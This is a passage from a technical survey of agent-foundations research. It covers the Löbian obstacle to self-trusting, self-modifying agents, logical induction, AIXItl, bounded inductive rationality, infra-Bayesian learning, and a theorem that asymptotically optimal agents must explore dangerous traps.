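Adding step 2 to the theory as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets a designer write a theory that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the axiom that everything the theory itself proves is true. By Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every statement.

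Fallenstein and Soares use an informal example, the procrastination paradox, to show how this much self-trust leads to bad decisions. An agent wants to ensure that it presses a button at some time, but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Either outcome would meet the goal, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

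In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback and has value 1. Waiting has the same value as the next version's action, and the self-trust axiom lets the agent prove that this value is at least 1. An agent using ordinary ZFC cannot prove this, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that a good remedy for the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

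Discounting blocks this particular argument because it makes waiting worse than pressing now. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, pressing one step later is worth only 0.9 times as much. But the unrestricted self-trust axiom would still make the theory inconsistent.

### Weaker theories for later generations

The simplest consistent remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axioms that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_4$ can then have four successors:

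| Generation | Theory it uses | Theories it can prove reliable | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T_4$ | $T_3,T_2,T_1,T_0$ | 4 |
| 2 | $T_3$ | $T_2,T_1,T_0$ | 3 |
| 3 | $T_2$ | $T_1,T_0$ | 2 |
| 4 | $T_1$ | $T_0$ | 1 |
| 5 | $T_0$ | None | 0 |

All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set. But each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, the first generation can prove that $T_3$ is consistent, but the second cannot.

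Starting at a higher level only delays when the agent runs out of theories. An agent that begins with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ and installs a new version every second runs out in less than 12 days. Fallenstein and Soares count staying the same as rewriting oneself into an identical program, so even an agent that never changes its code uses up a level at each step. If infinite ordinals replace the numbers, the agent need not fix the number of rewrites at the start, but it still runs out eventually because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

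### Chains that do not run out

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains two constructions of endless chains of agents in which each agent can prove that it should activate the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level.

One approach, parametric polymorphism, is due to Fallenstein. It uses a single theory $T_\kappa$, which contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement $\varphi$, the theory has the axiom

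$$\kappa>0\;\to\;\big(\Box\varphi(\kappa)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

where $\Box$ refers to proofs in $T_\kappa$ itself. If $T_\kappa$ proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude that it is true of $\kappa-1$, unless $\kappa$ is zero.

For a safety goal, the method can have each agent act only on a proof that its action begins a run of at least $\kappa$ safe steps, and otherwise shut down, which is always safe. Suppose an agent considers installing a copy of itself. If $\kappa$ is above zero, the axiom implies that any action the copy approves begins at least $\kappa-1$ safe steps. Installing the copy adds one more safe step, for a total of at least $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is zero, the requirement holds trivially. The agent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can approve another one with exactly the same theory.

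These proofs are trustworthy because the theorems of $T_\kappa$ are true for every value of $\kappa$, provided its arithmetic axioms are true. When $\kappa$ is 0, the extra axioms are vacuously true. If all the theorems are true for one value of $\kappa$, the axioms are true for the next value, and so are the theorems. A proof of $\kappa$ safe steps therefore guarantees 1,000 safe steps, or any other number. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents never discover anything about $\kappa$, so it does not decrease like the index of $T_4$.

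The method requires a goal that the agent can count in steps. The goal of pressing a button at some time does not involve $\kappa$. A successor's proof would show only that the button gets pressed if $\kappa$ is above zero, but the agent must prove this unconditionally. This limitation also prevents the agent from procrastinating.

Fallenstein and Soares describe another endless chain, in which each theory $T_n$ proves that the next one, $T_{n+1}$, is reliable about statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a program can check each $\psi(\ell)$. For example, $\psi(\ell)$ could be "the AI does not destroy the world up to time $\ell$". "The agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it.

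A comparison of discounted rewards can have the required form. Distant rewards carry little weight, so a calculation over finitely many steps bounds the error in the comparison. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent with computable, rational-valued utilities and discount factors can justify rewriting itself indefinitely, but they only outline the proof.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) developed a related method called model polymorphism for HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes expert assessments of their paper.

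### Proving that a proof will exist

Another approach keeps a single theory but changes what the agent must prove about its successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a toy problem in which someone either offers a program chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that begins with it.

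The obvious design accepts a successor if $T$ proves that all chains starting from it will keep accepting chocolate. When such a program considers itself as a successor, it meets the Löbian obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* replaces the direct requirement with this one:

$$\text{good}(X)\;\leftrightarrow\;X\text{ takes chocolate, and }\;\forall Y\,\big(X\text{ accepts }Y\to\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\big)$$

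The new program takes chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves that $Y$ is good. To show that this program is good, $T$ only has to prove that if $T$ proves $Y$ is good, then $T$ proves $Y$ is good. This is trivial, so the program accepts itself.

The drawback is that $T$ no longer proves that later successors will take the chocolate. It proves only that each accepted successor will come with a proof that it is good. A person who trusts $T$ can conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate, but $T$ does not prove this. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts $Y$ after finding a proof that a proof of $Y$'s goodness exists.

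A similar definition fails for goals that agents can postpone. In the button example, the definition would count a program as good if it presses the button or hands control to a program that $T$ proves is good. A program that always hands control to a copy of itself is then good exactly if $T$ proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, $T$ does prove that it is good, so the program meets the definition without ever pressing the button.

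Two other proposals restrict the successor or the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting a second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean forbidding changes to some of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that do not always know whether they know something, in a logic where Löb's theorem is not derivable. Such a logic can model beliefs based on incomplete evidence. But if an agent acts on proofs in an ordinary theory that includes arithmetic, all three rules still hold for those proofs.

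### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not by itself give a practical way around the obstacle. Write $\Box_k p$ for the statement that $p$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. For any fixed $k$, $T$ can prove $\Box_k p\to p$ by checking every text of at most $k$ symbols. If one of them is a proof of $p$, then $T$ proves $p$, and if none is, then $\Box_k p$ is false and the implication holds. But with an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about $4\times10^{180}$ texts of 100 symbols, so a program would need a shorter argument that works for any limit.

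Critch proved that Löb's theorem reappears for such general arguments. Let $p(k)$ be a statement that depends on a number $k$, and let $f$ be a computable function that grows fast enough. If $T$ proves that

$$\text{for every }k,\quad\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)$$

then $T$ proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold.

The same theorem helps programs to cooperate. Critch's program FairBot plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. It cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit set by $k$, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots can cooperate, though one might expect both to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first.

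Let $p(k)$ be the statement that two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate. Their code guarantees that if a short enough proof of $p(k)$ exists, then $p(k)$ is true. Critch's theorem then implies that they cooperate for all large enough $k$. FairBot can also cooperate with programs that differ from it, whereas an earlier program that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004 cooperates only with exact copies of itself and defects if the opponent's code has so much as an added comment.

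Löb's theorem helps FairBot because a proof of cooperation causes it to cooperate. In the button example, a proof that someone will press the button causes the agent not to press it.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements might trust itself without needing certainty. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues explored this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their belief $P$ gives a probability to every statement, including statements about $P$ itself. For all fractions $a$ and $b$, it satisfies

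$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Longrightarrow\;P\big(\text{“}a<P(\varphi)<b\text{”}\big)=1$$

They used a fixed-point argument, similar to the one for reflective oracles, to prove that such a $P$ exists. Consider a sentence $\varphi$ that is true exactly when $P(\varphi)<0.5$. If $P(\varphi)$ were 0.3, $P$ would have to give $\varphi$ probability 1, and if it were 0.7, $P$ would have to give $\varphi$ probability 0. The only possible value is 0.5. $P$ assigns probability 1 to this value being within any given positive distance of 0.5, but leaves open whether it is exactly 0.5 or slightly less.

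No one can use this system directly, because $P$ is not computable. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it is also subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that use updateless decision theory, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if utility depends only on outward behavior. But this does not involve trusting a later self, because a single calculation fixes every response in advance.

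The other version chooses each response separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose such an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red with probability $p$, red is worth $5p$ and green is worth $10(1-p)$, so it chooses red if $p$ is above two thirds. Pressing green both times would earn twice as much as pressing red both times, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

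Demski and colleagues prove that the second version never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions that exclude such cases. The proof considers an action that forces a particular later response:

$$\text{forcing a response}\;\le\;\text{best pair of actions}\;\le\;\text{letting the later self choose}$$

The terms are the values the agent expects. The second inequality rests on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know what its later self will choose, but it must value that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

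The agent on the island in an earlier section violates this assumption. Jumping and then swimming is worth 1, but the agent values jumping at 0.4 because it doubts that it will swim. If it could rewrite itself to guarantee that it would swim, it would do so and then jump. The theorem excludes this motive by assuming that the agent has no such doubt. It also covers only rewrites that change a single response and do not lead to further rewrites. Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches.

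*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice. If it does so by at most 0.05, and the other assumptions hold, rewriting can seem better by at most 0.05. For agents that learn, the paper argues that the average advantage of rewriting falls to zero, provided that the agent is required to explore or that extra conditions hold on how its decisions affect one another. Even if the average falls to zero, the agent can still make occasional large errors forever.

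### Does an agent need proof?

People trust their colleagues and their own future judgment without proving that either is reliable, and an artificial agent could presumably do the same. Hibbard adds that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation that uses the same probabilities.

Fallenstein and Soares defend formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, especially when an agent needs very high confidence in one property of a successor, though they agree that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. If a program rewrites itself a billion times and must keep the total risk of a disastrous change below one percent, the average risk per rewrite has to stay below about $10^{-11}$. Showing this for a single rewrite with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 300 billion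 independent tests without a failure.

A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* proposes shrinking the permitted risk with each generation so that the total stays small, much as Wu and colleagues' gate does with its tests. The reply is that the agent would still need a reason to trust the probability distribution behind its risk estimates.

In a response published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher writes that the systems they have in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. On this view, logic makes the problems of self-trust precise enough to study. Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems in systems that do not use proofs, and cite procrastination in probabilistic logic as an example. This is only weak evidence, because the example concerns another idealized system rather than a program that learns from tests.

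Proofs may also become easier to obtain. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof for each self-modification. If a fixed checker verifies those proofs, the system does not have to prove that the checker is sound, because its designers vouch for the checker from outside. The Löbian obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker with another that uses the same theory.

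## Guarantees for agents with limited computation

An agent that is optimal under a universal belief needs more computation than any machine can provide, so researchers have looked for standards that a limited agent can meet. These standards compare the agent with short programs, traders with little computing time, hypotheses it can test, or the worst outcome that a partial description of the world allows.

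### AIXI*tl*

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter described AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI. It chooses among all programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per action.

A more obvious design would consider only the environments that short, fast programs can compute, and then plan as AIXI does. Hutter points out that such an agent is guaranteed to do well only compared with agents that search every possible future. A chess program that searches this way in a reasonable time plays very badly.

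AIXI*tl* selects among complete policies instead. At each step, every program $p$ proposes an action and a rating $w_p(h)$ of its own prospects. To exclude exaggerated ratings, AIXI*tl* admits a program only if there is a proof that, after every history $h$,

$$w_p(h)\le V^p_\xi(h)$$

Here $V^p_\xi(h)$ is the reward to expect under the universal mixture $\xi$ if $p$ chooses every action from now on. (Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for all programs.) The agent works as follows:

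1. Before its first action, it checks every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps each program for which one of these strings is a valid proof.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps each, and gives a rating of 0 to any that has not finished.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.

Useful programs of this kind exist because a program can approximate the optimal value from below, stop after a fixed time and report its latest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl*'s rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof.

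The theorem compares programs by their ratings of themselves, which may be far below the rewards they would earn. Suppose program A would earn 0.9 but rates itself at 0.4, while program B would earn 0.5 and rates itself at 0.5. AIXI*tl* follows B. At the next step, B's rating may drop to 0.1 although its prospects are unchanged, and AIXI*tl* may then switch to a program that would earn only 0.2. So the theorem does not even ensure that the agent earns B's initial rating of 0.5.

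Each action takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps. With $l=100$, the agent must run about $1.3\times10^{30}$ programs. If each may take $t=10^6$ steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second needs about 40 billion years for one action. Yet 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text, and every 10 additional bits multiply the number of steps by 1,024. The search for proofs, which the agent does only once, takes about $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, or about $10^{307}$ for proofs of 1,000 bits.

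AIXI*tl* is a short program, but it is far too slow to be one of its own candidates. It is computable, though, so computable worlds that contain it have positive weight in $\xi$, unlike worlds that contain AIXI. AIXI*tl* still depends on the prior, as AIXI does, and it can miss a good program whose rating has no short proof. Hutter adds that a candidate must be able to take over from other programs at any time, which can be as hard as continuing another player's chess game.

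Hutter applied a similar method to problems for which a slow program already gives the right answer. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches for proofs that another program always gives the same answer as the slow one within some time bound, and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It is at most about five times slower than any program with such a proof, not counting the time to find the proof and calculate the bound. The search time does not depend on the input, so it matters less for harder inputs, but it can be enormous. An agent in an unknown environment also has no slow program that specifies the right action.

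*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) suggests, without proof, that simple designs like these, which would choose perfectly if given enough time, may be poor starting points for finding the best program for a real machine. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives guarantees for approximate agents from assumptions about how well a predictor approximates the ideal, which situations the approximation covers and how well the agent plans. It warns that a model trained on whole transcripts to predict actions and responses together does not automatically satisfy the first assumption, because the agent needs predictions of what its actions would cause.

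### Logical induction

An agent with limited computation is uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. A person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might assign a 10 percent probability to its being a 7. The laws of probability don't allow this, because the digit's value follows from basic arithmetic. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of $1+1=2$.

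*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true. On each day $n$, the agent sets a price for every sentence, while a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

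A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. More precisely, the trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, and the set of these values has a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the price of "$1+1=2$" stays at \$0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most \$50 and gains 50 cents every day after that. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

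Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all efficient traders, each with a budget, into a single trader. Because this trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which it cannot make a profit that day. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to these prices, which limits the profit on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. The combined trader therefore never gains more than \$1 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so none can.

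Many other properties follow from the criterion. The prices converge, and their limits obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches \$1, even if its proof appears only much later. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

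A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.8". At a price of 0.7 the sentence is true, so traders would buy it, and at 0.9 it is false, so they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.8 as $n$ grows. A reflective oracle handles a similar contradiction by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor's price is a definite number, but so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it is above or below.

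The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Let $f(n)$ be a later day, and let $I_n$ be a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the price of $\varphi_n$ on that day passes $p$. If $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$ and $\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)$ is 1 when $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_n[\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)\,I_n]\;\gtrsim\;p\;\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$$

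The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall on the left side goes to zero as $n$ grows. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it would give that sentence a probability of at least about 95 percent now.

The gradual change in $I_n$ is necessary. Suppose $\varphi_n$ is "the inductor's price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". A sharp threshold would require the inductor to trust a later price of exactly 0.5, but it should not, because the sentence is false if the later price is 0.5 or more.

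This kind of trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the inductor never has to prove that its reasoning is sound. For any computable $f$, it learns to assign high probability to the claim that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols derives a contradiction from its theory. But the probability it assigns to the theory being consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent can trust its later beliefs without trusting its later actions. If it chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor, its expectations for actions it never takes could remain wrong, as they do for the agent on the island. Sometimes choosing at random would help. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* applies inductors to self-modification. The theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes in four places that the agent knows all logical facts,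 and the paper replaces all four uses of this assumption with one condition on an inductor.

### Why logical induction has no useful rate

The guarantees of logical induction hold eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence $\varphi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, a day after which the price of $\varphi$ must stay above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is a theorem. One could then run two searches at once:

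- Look for a proof of $\varphi$.
- Look for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after the calculated one on which the price is at most $1-\varepsilon$.

If $\varphi$ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If $\varphi$ is not a theorem, the limit of its price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

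This rules out a general bound but not useful bounds for particular kinds of sentences, though so far the theory offers little help with those either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory does not provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, or upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it doesn't use its resources efficiently or select which questions are worth thinking about. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the criterion as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

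### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea directly to decisions. In each round $t$, the agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates that option's reward as $\alpha_t$ and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It aims only for a high reward in the current round. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$.

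A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le0$$

It must also have a reason for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than $\alpha_t$ in infinitely many rounds. To get one, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in a set $M$ of test rounds. The record of the hypothesis,

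$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must then fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its current wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and reward estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances grow without limit in total, so its wealth can always recover enough for another test. But the allowances for all hypotheses total less than 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

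The agent's computing time per round grows only slightly faster than the limit on the hypotheses' computing time. The agent must exceed this limit because, except in trivial cases, no agent within it can satisfy the criterion for all hypotheses within it. As with AIXI*tl*, the agent is outside the class it is compared with.

If some option in each round demonstrably gives at least a certain reward when chosen, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of those guaranteed minimums. A similar result holds for rewards that are fixed but look random to the agent. Suppose one option's reward is a distant binary digit of π and another's is 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the second option in almost every round.

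### Choices that depend on the chooser

These results also cover problems that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a second option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option in almost every round. One hypothesis recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

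Sublinear regret would be the wrong standard here. If an agent takes the safe option in a share $f$ of the rounds, it earns $f/2$ per round. In hindsight, always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5, and always taking the other would have earned $f$ if the payoffs had stayed as they were. The average regret is therefore

$$\max\left\{\tfrac12,f\right\}-\tfrac f2\;\ge\;\tfrac14$$

The agent's reward is lowest at $f=1/2$, where it earns 0.25 per round, half of what the safe option would give. An agent can achieve sublinear regret if it has random numbers that the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues see no reason to require an agent to randomize, since minimizing regret can mean giving up reward.

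When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each eventually averages at least the highest payoff it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Almost any outcome that meets this minimum for both agents is possible. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, some pairs of agents learn to cooperate almost always, even though each cares only about the current round. For example, they may happen to test defection in the same rounds. Each then earns only 1, so a hypothesis that promises 3, the reward for defecting against a cooperator, loses 2 from its record with every test. Other pairs defect in 99 percent of rounds, so the theorem does not predict cooperation.

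### Sets of distributions in place of a grain of truth

An agent that is much smaller than its world may have no hypothesis that describes the world completely. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that, in a model of a financial market, a Bayesian trader whose hypotheses omit the true distribution has regret that grows linearly with time, and it eventually loses its entire market share to any competitor with sublinear regret. If its prior is wrong by $\varepsilon$, it survives for a time of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ against a competitor with constant regret. Reducing the error tenfold therefore delays the loss about a hundredfold but does not prevent it.

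Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a mathematical framework for this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first post in their series (2020), presents it as a way to do without the grain-of-truth assumption. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed by giving a set of probability distributions for each action. The environment may choose any member of the set at each step, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. Kusum's incomplete models under reflective oracles are similar, but they concern prediction.

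*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements well, but people may react to it in ways that no fixed probabilities describe. Suppose that, in one model, the robot's probability of delivering a parcel on time is between 0.6 and 0.9 if it takes a crowded corridor and 0.5 if it takes the stairs. The corridor has the better worst case, so the model's value is 0.6.

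If $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that model $M$ allows after action $a$, the regret of an algorithm $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\left(T\max_a\min_{\nu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the environment. A robot that averages 0.6 has no regret under this model, even if the people are always helpful and it could have averaged 0.9. The guarantee improves if the class also contains a more specific model that is true. For example, if another model correctly puts the corridor's probability between 0.85 and 0.9, low regret requires an average close to 0.85. Several models can be true at once, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the most favorable of them promises.

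Comparing the agent with the best achievable worst-case performance avoids a problem that arises when it is compared with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that, in an adversarial environment, regret relative to the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Their algorithm maintains an estimate of the environment, using a method that imitates a prediction market. It then chooses actions so that any model on which it would do badly is one that its observations will soon distinguish from the estimate. For environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order

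$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound becomes 10 times as large and the old one about 22 times. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only after enough episodes.

Kosoy had already derived upper and lower regret bounds for simpler repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that these agents outperform classical learning methods in the worst case, which they are designed for. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows only as $\sqrt T$ in their setting. So far, their theory helps agents whose hypotheses are too simple for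 the world more than it helps agents with little time to compute.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agent in these theorems is still separate from its environment. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, listed on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page as "a formal theory of naturalized induction", is meant to remove this separation. The agent has joint beliefs about the physical world and about what programs output, and uses them to infer which computations the world is running, including its own. Its goal can then be about those computations instead of a reward that arrives through an input channel.

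A major objection to the theory is its monotonicity condition, under which the agent may never prefer a world merely because fewer computations run in it. The agent therefore cannot treat a computation as worse than nothing, even one that amounts to intense suffering, so the theory cannot represent the goal of preventing such computations. It is also unclear how well the theory identifies agents in a physical world. A 2022 project proposal, also listed on the *Infra-Bayesianism* page, set out to test the theory's definition of an agent.

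### What the standards assume and leave out

| | Main assumption | When the guarantee applies | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI*tl* | The universal mixture is a good belief, and good programs have short proofs | From the first action, after the proof search | About $2^l\cdot t$ steps per action |
| Logical induction | The theory behind the list of theorems is consistent | Eventually, with no computable bound | Computable but impractical |
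| Bounded inductive rationality | Only the current reward matters, and the agent can keep testing | In the limit | Grows slightly faster than the hypotheses' time limit |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | At least one partial model is true | After finitely many rounds, with a known bound in some settings | No efficient algorithm in general |

The standards also differ in what they allow when there are traps. Suppose the earlier machine, whose button ends all reward, gives 0.5 per step until the agent presses the button. A boundedly rational inductive agent must eventually press it if one of its hypotheses always recommends doing so and promises a reward of 1. The agent's estimates cannot stay near 1 while its rewards are 0.5, so the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, and the agent must test it before it can justifiably reject it. After pressing the button, the agent can satisfy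 the criterion by estimating 0 forever.

Appel and Kosoy's setting excludes such permanent traps, because every episode offers the same sets of distributions, whatever happened before. AIXI*tl* leaves the button alone only if the highest-rated program does. A logical inductor can estimate what would happen if the button were pressed, but the logical induction criterion does not determine how an agent should use that estimate.

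## Safety guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

Several agents in earlier sections keep testing unfamiliar actions, so they can fall into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments can hardly avoid such traps. The alternative is to accept a weaker standard of performance in exchange for some safety guarantee. Most agents designed this way leave risky choices to a trusted mentor.

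### Why an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything

Suppose the earlier machine gives a reward of 0.9 at every step until the agent presses the button, and 0 from then on. Another computable environment is identical until the first press, but then gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that never presses the button sees the same history in both environments, and in the second its value stays 0.1 below the optimum. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must close this gap in every computable environment, so it eventually presses the button. On the first machine, it then never receives a reward again.

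The general proof has the same form and covers any computable plan of fixed length and any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. If the agent carried out the plan in such situations only $n$ times, it would fail in the environment where the next attempt brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.

Let $E$ be an event, such as the agent's destruction. Suppose the agent keeps reaching situations in which some computable plan would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After $n$ separate attempts at the plan, the probability that $E$ has not happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it falls below one percent after 459 attempts. Therefore, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that such situations stop recurring.

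Cohen and colleagues call an advanced agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. Losing access to destruction might also be harmless, for example if someone has fenced off the only cliff. Cohen and colleagues make a related comparison with parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore until the child can judge which risks to avoid. The theorem applies to every event, so $E$ could also be harm to other people.

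The proof needs the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, so designers could avoid the conclusion by ruling out some environments in advance. It also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. If the machine gave a reward of 1 before the button was pressed, the agent would have nothing to gain from the press. But all known asymptotically optimal agents explore enough for the conclusion to hold without this second assumption. A similar theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, but only for events that remain accessible in a lasting share of time steps.

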